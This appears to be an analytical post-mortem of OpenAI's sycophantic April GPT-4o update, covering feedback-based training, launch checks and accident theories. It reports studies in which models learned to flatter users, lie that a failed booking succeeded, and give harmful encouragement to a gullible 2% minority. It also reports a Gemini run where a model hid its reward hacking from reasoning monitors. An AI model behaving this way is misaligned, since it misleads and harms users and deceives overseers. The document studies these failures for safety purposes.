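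If most users in a dataset are right, rewarding agreement with them may teach a model to agree without teaching it to check whether the user is right. Training can also amplify a weak preference. A standard reward model fitted to a 59% win rate would score the agreeable answer about 0.36 higher. With b at 0.05, as in the earlier example, the reward formula would then multiply the odds of agreement by more than a thousand unless other signals oppose it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the three datasets, so they did not measure how much of the preference would carry over to a trained model.

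### A comparison, a click and a return visit

"User approval" can mean several kinds of feedback, which leave out different things.

| Feedback | Who gives it | When | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | An annotator following guidelines, usually on someone else's question | After reading two or more answers | The asker's own stake, and any later consequences |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A user who chooses to rate an answer to their own question | Usually during or just after the conversation | The answer they might have had instead, the reason for the click, and everyone who didn't click |
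| Return visit | Any user, without intending to give feedback | Days or weeks later | Which answer brought them back, and whether it did them any good |

An annotator sees alternative answers side by side, while a ChatGPT user normally sees only one. This matters a lot for flattery, because someone who is told their business plan is brilliant may well prefer an answer that points out its flaw if they can see both.

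Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that new Meta AI users whose first-day ratings had a thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A thumbs-down share ten points higher was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot probably both click thumbs-up more and return more.

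Very few users give feedback. Meta's users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, and the hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what Meta calls "AI bonding". When so few people click, the feedback can favour the answer that pleased fewer users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people receive a candid answer and 60% of them are pleased, while another 10,000 receive a flattering one and only 50% are pleased. Displeased readers click thumbs-down 1% of the time in both groups. Pleased readers click thumbs-up 0.5% of the time after candour but 2% after flattery, because they react more strongly to flattery. The candid answer then gets 30 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and the flattering one gets 100 and 50. Candour pleased more people, but thumbs-up make up only 43% of its clicks, compared with 67% for flattery.

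Selection could also skew the feedback against flattery, if people who notice it are annoyed enough to click thumbs-down. A company can't tell from the clicks alone which way they are skewed. It would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who never click.

### Training on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when a language model is trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. Over several rounds, the Llama model talked with these simulated users and trained on their ratings.

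In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rated it well for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to lie that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic by having only 2% of them reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rated sensibly. The model learned to recognise the 2% from background notes that made them sound gullible or dependent. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with almost everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. Adding safety data during training reduced the harm only a little.

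The researchers designed the simulated users to like harmful answers, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback can affect a model, but not how often real people give it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined them with several other signals. The 2% result is still relevant to the April update because it shows that having mostly sensible users is not enough protection. If a model can tell which users want validation, ratings from a small minority can shape how it treats that minority.

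Han and colleagues trained models to earn heart reactions from real users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the reward model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users tended to leave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the training partly rewarded messages for appearing when people click rather than for helping them. In the version with the largest weight on hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

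### How people rate an answer that flatters them

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review of the field, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained that research on sycophancy did not evaluate how people perceive it. Much of the evidence above has this weakness because it relies on language models to classify answers as agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people directly, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

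In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The chatbot had one of two hidden instructions, which the paper's 2025 preprint quotes. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who got the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

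The other two experiments used written dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person at the centre to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person, read one reply and wrote a letter to the other party. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. A warmer or more mechanical tone hardly changed the ratings, so endorsement seems to have mattered more than friendliness.

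Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as endorsement. Few people enjoy being told that their conduct was morally unacceptable, so endorsement's 9% advantage in quality over such replies is rather modest, and a candid but sympathetic answer might have eliminated it. The experiments are good evidence that people reward validation over condemnation, but weaker evidence that they reward it over tactful honesty, which is what a better ChatGPT would offer.

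These findings also cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If flattery makes people want to come back, a company that measures satisfaction by return visits will reward flattery again. The participants only said they intended to return, and nobody checked whether they did. But many of them called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and someone who believes they were treated fairly has little reason to change their rating later.

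Flattery wins less approval in technical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the first, but rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference. A study this small could miss a moderate preference either way. If the ratings really are equal, though, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from such users would neither encourage nor discourage sycophancy in a model.

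### Automated judges and memory

A company can reward agreement without using any user feedback. Developers often have one language model grade another's answers against a written rubric, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics can favour flattery. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because they seemed likely to make the grading model favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude wrote one rubric that stressed it and another that suppressed it. The prompts never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

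The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model against each rubric for 1,000 steps. On average, models trained to stress a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress it, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. For 20 randomly chosen values, it was positive for some and negative for others. The effect is modest and depends on the wording, but it is another way that training can reward flattery. OpenAI has not said whether any of its April signals came from a judge of this kind.

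Memory affects the model's behaviour later, when it is already answering users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, messages from invented people, written to invite sycophancy. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long stretch of unrelated science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The profile's effect weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message.

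The invented people expressed their preferences more plainly than real ones do, so the true effect is probably smaller. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues, who used context from real users and found that memory profiles often made models agree more. OpenAI had reported no evidence that memory had a broad effect. These experiments make such an effect more plausible, but they can't show how much memory contributed in April.

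Memory and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback could also reinforce each other. The model in the 2024 experiment identified people who would reward encouragement by using cues similar to the facts that memory stores about a user. None of these studies trained a model on real users' feedback while also giving it stored facts about those users, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### What real thumbs data show

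The closest public substitute for OpenAI's data comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used an automated classifier to find exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over a personal decision. Among those that could distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as agreeing that the user was the victim of a conspiracy.

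In all three categories, the thumbs-up rate was above the average for rated conversations, and the pattern held across topics. Where the transcript showed actual harm, users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave much lower ratings than average. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Delayed feedback might therefore catch bad advice about a text message to an ex-partner, but it would be less useful against a delusion.

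Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented prompts, using it to select answers did not much change the rate of these harmful patterns. That fits the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, in which users' raw reactions lean further towards validation than their more deliberate judgments do. The comparison is loose because the prompts were invented, while the thumbs ratings came from real conversations.

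The Claude data share the weaknesses of all thumbs data. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer, and people who click may differ from those who don't. OpenAI has published neither its April thumbs data nor an analysis of them, but evidence from elsewhere supports its claim that such feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable answers. It is also fairly likely that thumbs favoured validation in conversations about relationships, beliefs and personal decisions, where the April model gave some of its most worrying replies. The evidence is much weaker for factual and technical questions. The thumbs signal plausibly pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, but the evidence can't establish how strongly, or whether the signal would have caused the April behaviour without the other changes.

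## Why the tests and the expert testers did not stop the launch

OpenAI examined the finished model, HH, in several ways before releasing it. HH's flattery was obvious enough that ordinary users began complaining about it on the first day. The table shows what OpenAI's four kinds of check measured and how much power each had over a launch.

| Check | What it measured | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
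| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed prompts | Low scores could knock out a candidate, but OpenAI has published no thresholds |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, OpenAI calls these evaluations "blocking" |
| Vibe checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and faithful to the Model Spec, in the judgment of experienced model designers | Only if the people deciding on the launch chose to act on them |
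| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | A bad result probably would have, but OpenAI has stated no rule |

OpenAI also tests for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, and hires people to attack its models, but it does this only for frontier models and risky new features. It expected the April update to be "fairly subtle".

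OpenAI said its offline evaluations "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. Good scores on mathematics or coding show almost nothing about flattery, because an exam question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a baseline GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special instructions, with three versions whose system prompts made them objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic. All four scored between 53.0% and 54.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. They were then asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and a user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version with 8.7%.

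OpenAI's personality evaluations might have been more informative, but the company hasn't said which traits raised a model's score. If warmth and encouragement did, HH could have passed because it was flattering.

The safety evaluations could block HH, but they mostly tested for problems other than sycophancy. Someone who asks for praise of a bad business plan isn't malicious, and the model has nothing to refuse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, measured how much a safety verdict based on refusals can miss. Refusal explained at most 35% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how severe the sycophancy was. Two sets of protective instructions looked equally successful on refusal, scoring 99.90% and 99.39%, but average severity was 1.42 with one and 1.16 with the other. In five of the seven prompt categories, between a fifth and half of the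 judges' votes included a note that the user had not asked for anything harmful.

OpenAI's test questions about suicide and health were closer to the April failures. They could have included a case about a user who had stopped taking medication, the situation that drew the reply "I am so proud of you". OpenAI has not published HH's answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test set lacked such a case or HH handled it properly in testing.

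### The missing sycophancy test

No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that work on sycophancy tests was under way when HH came out.

The company had already written down much of what such a test would need. The edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) in force at the launch was dated 11 April, two weeks earlier, and its section on sycophancy included worked examples. In one, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about McDonald's food in a hotel room. The acceptable answer praises the poem's specificity, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it departs from the traditional syllable pattern. The unacceptable answer only praises the poem. In another example, from the section on honesty, someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks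 whether she will forgive them, and the unacceptable answer is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." The Spec also includes a rule that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester could easily automate a check of this rule by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and comparing the two answers.

OpenAI had already started to build a test of this kind. It announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that it had begun gathering difficult prompts to test "each principle in the Model Spec". It wrote the prompts with AI models and expert reviewers, reported that its models had improved since the previous May, and published the prompts. The set presumably covered sycophancy, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone ran it on HH. Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that every rule in the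 Spec that a model might break needs a test.

Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists it among the public datasets that OpenAI could have used. In it, a user states a view on philosophy, politics or language research and then asks a question with two possible answers. A model that ignores the user's view should match it about half the time. Naveed and Fain's baseline model matched it between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, depending on the subject.

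The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy but asked what the tests would have shown. The answer depends a lot on the test. Anthropic's test measures agreement with opinions, while the complaints about HH were largely about praise and encouragement, which can vary separately. Sharma and colleagues' test seems a better match, because it measures whether an assistant praises work more when the user claims to like it. But Naveed and Fain found that this test could not separate ordinary from extreme sycophancy. Excluding ties, feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the work in 94.7% of comparisons for the baseline, 90.4% for the extremely sycophantic version and 65.2% for the objective version. A team that compared the extremely sycophantic version only with the baseline,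 as a new model with its predecessor, could have approved it.

Other tests did distinguish them. In one, the researchers described the same personal conflict from each side and counted how often a model told both parties that they were in the right. The baseline did this in 24.6% of cases and the extremely sycophantic version in 62.7%. OpenAI would therefore have needed several tests. It would also have needed to limit the level of sycophancy as well as any increase, because GG, the version before HH, was already flattering. But HH's flattery was crude enough that someone reading its answers to a modest set of business plans, poems and personal decisions would very probably have noticed it.

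### How the decision was made

The two accounts of the launch are mostly consistent. HH stood out among the handful of candidates that reached A/B testing. Users preferred its responses and came back to it more often, and the ChatGPT product team tracked return visits closely.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disagreed. One of its members told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations, and validated users in over-the-top language. The public made nearly the same complaints a few days later. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer and less robotic, so it probably wasn't reacting out of a general dislike of friendly chatbots.

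OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update, HH, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B results. The company launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". OpenAI had introduced those checks to catch problems that the other methods might miss, so a disagreement was a reason to look closer, and it is not clear why anyone expected the other methods to settle it.

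Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law listed this among its unanswered questions, along with what score a model had to reach before release. OpenAI also has not said whether anyone proposed delaying the launch a few days to find out what was bothering the testers.

### Whether anyone had named the problem

Accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that Model Behavior's Slack channel about sycophancy was opened before the decision to launch.

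Both statements could be literally true. People in the Slack channel may have discussed sycophancy without entering it in whatever record the launch reviewers read. OpenAI's phrase "as part of" is consistent with this. The testers may also have described the same behaviour in different terms. A manager could easily have treated a complaint about "over-the-top language" as a matter of style, even if the tester was worried about flattery. Or the channel may have been about GPT-4o in general. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the model's sycophancy "for a while", and the March version had the same fault.

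Timing could also explain the conflict. If the team opened the channel after the hands-on tests had ended, or after the launch, OpenAI's sentence would be accurate and the article would have the order of events slightly wrong. People interviewed seven months later can misremember that order, especially when they know the outcome. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to say it had missed the problem rather than overruled a warning.

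In both accounts, testers objected before the launch and the users' response outweighed their objections. The remaining dispute is over whether the people who approved HH knew that the objection was about sycophancy, which the Model Spec told models to avoid. The channel's creation date, its member list and the testers' written reports would probably settle this, and they may still become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 that demanded records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects.

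### Why an approval test could not check for flattery

OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and then used the same kind of clicks in an A/B test to help judge whether the training had worked. Such a test is useful for finding out whether users dislike a model, but poor at detecting when they like it for a bad reason.

The problem is easy to write down. Let q be how useful a model's answers are and f how flattering they are. The user-feedback signal in training and the score in the A/B test are then roughly

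training signal = q + a·f

A/B score = q + c·f + random error

where a and c measure how much credit users give for flattery. If a is positive, the signal pushes the model towards flattery. The A/B score counts against the result only if c is negative, meaning that users in the test punish what users in the training data rewarded. Since both groups were ChatGPT users reacting to ChatGPT's answers, a and c probably had the same sign. Adding more users to the test would shrink the random error but leave c·f as it was.

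Besides clicks, the A/B test measured side-by-side preferences, which are somewhat better evidence than clicks on a single answer, and usage patterns, which show whether people come back. But both still measure what users like, and OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked "the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail.

Naveed and Fain ran what amounts to a small A/B test on their four versions. Each of 200 people discussed three contested topics, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one randomly assigned version. On a five-point scale, people gave the objective version 3.66 for respect and the extremely sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version also scored lower on satisfaction than every other version, and lower on trust than the baseline. The researchers found no significant difference on these measures between the baseline and either sycophantic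 version. A company choosing by such ratings would have rejected the objective version and found no problem with the extremely sycophantic one.

The experiment cannot show that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests, and their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree. If extra sycophancy did not increase approval in this experiment, HH may have won partly because it was better at other things. But with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small preference that a larger A/B test would detect.

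Measuring results instead of approval does not always help either. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader found no detectable difference between the versions in the quality of the final emails. The task may have been too easy for bad feedback to matter.

OpenAI also used A/B results to choose among candidates, so the test selected once more for users' approval. Suppose each of five candidates independently has a 10% chance of being sycophantic, and a sycophantic candidate always beats a candid one. The winner is then sycophantic if at least one of the five is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If flattery made no difference to users, the chance would stay at 10%. The real figure was presumably somewhere in between.

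HH pleased users in the A/B test but drew ridicule within hours of its release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attributed the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may have differed from the average user in the test. After the release, users could also compare their replies with other people's. Cheng (2025) pointed out that sycophancy is hard for users or developers to recognise from a single query when the question is personal or social, because there is no factual answer to check against. Someone who is told that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but the pattern is obvious once hundreds of people post the same compliment. OpenAI's testers could also compare replies, because they talked to the model at length. OpenAI could have made similar comparisons in the A/B test by having people read a sample of the conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up.

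### How much the testers' warning was worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the A/B result and the testers' warning could have been weighed together. Suppose that 10% of candidate updates are seriously sycophantic and the rest are sound. Because users like flattery, 90% of sycophantic updates get a good A/B result, compared with 70% of sound ones. The expert testers flag 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. Suppose also that, within each group, the testers are equally likely to flag an update whether or not its A/B result is good.

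In a hypothetical set of 1,000 updates, 100 are sycophantic and 900 are sound. A/B results are good for 90 of the sycophantic updates and 630 of the sound ones. The testers flag 54 of those 90 and 63 of those 630. Of the 117 updates that users liked and testers flagged, 54, or about 46%, are sycophantic.

| What OpenAI would know | Chance that the update is sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
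| Good A/B result | 12.5% |
| Good A/B result, no flag from testers | 6% |
| Good A/B result, flag from testers | 46% |

With these numbers, the good A/B result makes sycophancy slightly more likely, so a manager would be wrong to count it against the testers' flag. It is still evidence that the model is useful.

The dispute over the Slack channel matters here too, because a specific complaint is better evidence than a vague one. Suppose that testers complain of "sycophancy" in half of sycophantic updates but only 2% of sound ones. That complaint, together with a good A/B result, would raise the chance that an update is sycophantic to about 78%. The decision to launch was a gamble at roughly even odds in this example if the people who approved it heard only that HH "felt" slightly off, but it is much harder to defend if they heard that HH was sycophantic.

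The assumption of independence is generous. Testers who knew that users had preferred HH may have softened their objections, in which case a flag would be stronger evidence than these numbers imply. But testers on the same team influence one another. A second flag would raise the chance to about 84% if it were independent, but would add no evidence if the second tester merely repeated the first.

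### The cost of acting on every doubt

The case for launching had some merit, because experts' impressions are noisy and any change of tone will bother someone used to the old one. If the testers in the example flagged 40% of sound updates instead of 10%, a popular update they flagged would have only an 18% chance of being sycophantic. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to earlier updates that caused no trouble. The public knows about this warning because HH failed, which makes the testers look more reliable than they may have been.

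A rule that any tester's unease blocks a launch would also delay many sound updates. If ten testers each object to 10% of sound updates, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to 65% of those updates. Users would wait longer for real improvements, such as the better problem-solving in science and mathematics that OpenAI promised with HH. Testers might also keep minor doubts to themselves if they knew that a casual remark could hold up months of work.

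In the main example, blocking every update that the team flags despite a good A/B result would prevent 54 bad launches and delay 63 sound ones. Launching them all makes sense only if a bad launch does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. That is hard to believe for a product with 500 million weekly users, some of whom were asking about their medication. A week's delay does some harm, but OpenAI could have released the same model afterwards.

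Mowshowitz proposed letting the testers collectively stop a launch until somebody convinced them that it should go ahead. That would at least have required OpenAI to find out why HH felt wrong before releasing it, which the company could have done with little effort. If a short sycophancy test caught 90% of sycophantic updates and wrongly failed 5% of sound ones, then among the 117 doubtful updates in the example, an update that failed the test would have a 94% chance of being sycophantic, and one that passed would have about an 8% chance.

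## Whether it was an accident of complexity and control

HH reached the public without any machine breaking down, and OpenAI has described no breach of its release procedure. Two theories of industrial disasters may explain how that can happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed technology whose parts interact in ways operators cannot follow in time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blames weak control over a hazardous process, and counts managers among the controllers.

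### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In what he called a component failure accident, a part breaks and the damage spreads along a path the designers foresaw, as when a pump seizes and the engine it cools overheats. In a system accident, several failures, which may each be trivial, interact in a way nobody had planned for. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, stress that operators cannot comprehend the events that lead to a system accident.

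Perrow held that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot quickly understand. It tends to be high when one part does several jobs or when operators have only indirect measurements of the system's state. At Three Mile Island, a light showed only that the control system had sent a relief valve the command to close. The valve had stuck open, and operators took more than two hours to realise it. The other property is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another with little time or slack to intervene. Operators cannot postpone their response to an overheating reactor, whereas a university can usually put off a decision until next term.

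Perrow thought that a system that was both complex and tightly coupled would have a system accident sooner or later, however well people ran it. Complexity requires decentralised control, because the people closest to the trouble must be free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires centralised control, because everyone must carry out the prescribed steps at once. No organisation can fully do both. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because he expected them to be frequent.

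### Complexity in the training, slack in the schedule

In OpenAI's account, changes that looked beneficial alone did harm together, which sounds like interactive complexity. Some of Perrow's warning signs were present too. OpenAI used user approval both as a reward in training and as a measure of success in the A/B test, so a bias in it distorted both. OpenAI's measurements were also indirect, since it treats its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is". A week after the launch, the company still had only an "early assessment" of the cause.

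However, as the worked example of combined reward signals showed, a jump in flattery can come from simple addition, without any hidden interaction. Perrow's definition also requires several failures, and none of the training changes had failed to do what its designers wanted. The bigger difficulty is that HH's sycophancy was easy to recognise, even though its cause was hard to trace. Sycophancy had a name and an entry in the Model Spec, the testers sensed that something was off, and members of the public saw the flattery in HH's replies on the first day without knowing anything about reward signals. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, could not tell what state their reactor was in.

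The evidence on coupling is more mixed. OpenAI monitored the new model for two days before acting and then took about 24 hours to replace it. It had the late-March version ready as a substitute, and it could change the system prompt in the meantime. OpenAI had even more slack before the launch, because an unreleased model does users no harm. Williams and Yampolskiy write that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings and added to the operators' confusion. OpenAI's A/B test results also conflicted with its testers' judgment, but the company could have taken a week to find out which to believe.

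On the other hand, the update reached nearly everyone within about two days. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a single default personality for 500 million weekly users and admitted that one default "can't capture every preference". A human adviser who becomes a flatterer harms only their own clients, but HH's flattery reached people all over the world at once. A rollback on Tuesday also couldn't help someone who had acted on bad advice on Friday. A user praised for deciding to stop medication may miss the next dose within a few hours, and nobody at OpenAI was in a position to intervene.

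These observations are compatible because the huge audience mainly affects how much harm a fault can do. Perrow treated catastrophic potential separately from coupling, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. OpenAI could also have reduced its exposure without changing anything else. If it had kept the update at 5% of users for those four days, about 25 million weekly users would have received it, which is probably still enough to produce the same mocking screenshots.

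On balance, the April update was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because his two conditions, complexity and tight coupling, did not occur in the same place. The training was complex, but OpenAI had plenty of time for it. Tight coupling existed, if anywhere, between a reply and what the user did next, but that was a simple sequence in which the user asked for support, received it and acted. OpenAI's process for updating ChatGPT belongs with the universities and research firms that Perrow classed as complex but loosely coupled.

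Perrow's argument for inevitability therefore does not apply either. The dilemma between central and local control is serious when hesitation can be fatal, but OpenAI could have let its testers halt the launch and risked only a delay. Researchers in a rival school, high reliability theory, doubt the dilemma even in dangerous industries. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, they point to organisations that avoid major accidents for long periods by sharing goals and a safety culture throughout while leaving decisions to people on the spot. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the expected wait is longer than the system's life. That is less reassuring for ChatGPT, because a company that releases five major updates in a year has many chances to make a rare mistake.

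### A component failure at Google

A training error at Google provides a useful contrast. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Google avoids penalising that text because a model may learn to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it.

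Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, the model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to whatever applied the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

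This was a component failure in Perrow's sense. One part of the training acted on text it should have left alone, which caused the result Google's rule was meant to prevent, and the effect disappeared when the fault was removed. The failure was not obvious, though, because someone who looked only at the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less.

OpenAI has reported no comparable malfunction. Its user-feedback signal rewarded answers that users liked, as its designers intended, and its A/B test correctly showed that users liked HH. If the update was an accident, the theory that explains it must allow for parts that work as designed.

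### Leveson's account of control

Leveson's theory does allow for this. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat is a simple controller. It gives a boiler commands (on or off) and gets feedback from the room (the temperature). If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, the room will go cold although nothing has broken, because the thermostat's reading no longer matches the room. Leveson analyses companies in the same way. Managers, teams and computer programs are all controllers, and each acts on a picture of the process it controls, called a process model. Accidents happen when this model is wrong or the controller's commands are too weak.

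Engineers use STAMP in two ways. To look for trouble in advance, they use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out in four stages:

1. Identify the losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always meet.
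2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For every command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. For every unsafe command, work out why someone might give it.

After an accident, investigators can use a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). They draw the same kind of diagram, then ask what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed sensible at the time. Mylius lists earlier uses of the method on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

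### The control structure of the April update

An outsider can apply CAST to the April update only in outline. A proper investigation would involve interviews and internal records, whereas the sketch below is inferred from OpenAI's statements and reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI refers to itself only as "we" in its long statement, so assigning a belief to a particular team involves some guesswork.

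The main loss was harm to people who acted on ChatGPT's encouragement when they needed to be corrected or questioned. The hazard was a version of ChatGPT that validated whatever users said, which is dangerous when a user is, for example, delusional or about to stop a treatment. The safety constraint was that ChatGPT must not endorse a belief or plan when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. A second necessary constraint was that OpenAI must find and stop any version that violates the first before releasing it widely.

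The training team controlled the model by choosing and weighting reward signals. It seems to have believed that changes that had tested well individually would also work well together, and that the primary reward signal still held sycophancy in check. It had no measurement of sycophancy that could have corrected these beliefs.

**The evaluation suite** was a sensor, like the thermometer in a thermostat. HH did well on what the suite measured, and people took this to mean that HH was good overall. The suite's designers had no link to colleagues researching related problems, whose work had not, in OpenAI's words, "become part of the deployment process".

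**The Model Behavior team** had the most accurate picture of HH. It could report that the model felt off, but it lacked the authority to stop the launch. The team may also have assumed that the decision-makers understood "off" to mean flattering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, explains why permission to speak is not enough. The organisation needs to have "agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive", so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

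**The product team** took users' approval in the A/B test, and their return visits, as evidence that HH was good for them. It had no feedback on how the advice turned out. Its understanding of how people used ChatGPT was also out of date. OpenAI said that many users now asked for help with intimate matters, which had been less common a year earlier and which the company had not made a priority. Too much encouragement can do more damage there than in help with a spreadsheet. Mylius mentions this type of flaw, in which the controller's process model becomes outdated as circumstances change.

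OpenAI's leadership decided which problems could block a launch. It apparently treated personality as a quality issue rather than a safety issue, since OpenAI conceded that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. Leadership also expected the update to be subtle. There was no formal way to raise a doubt about the model's personality with leadership as a reason to stop the launch.

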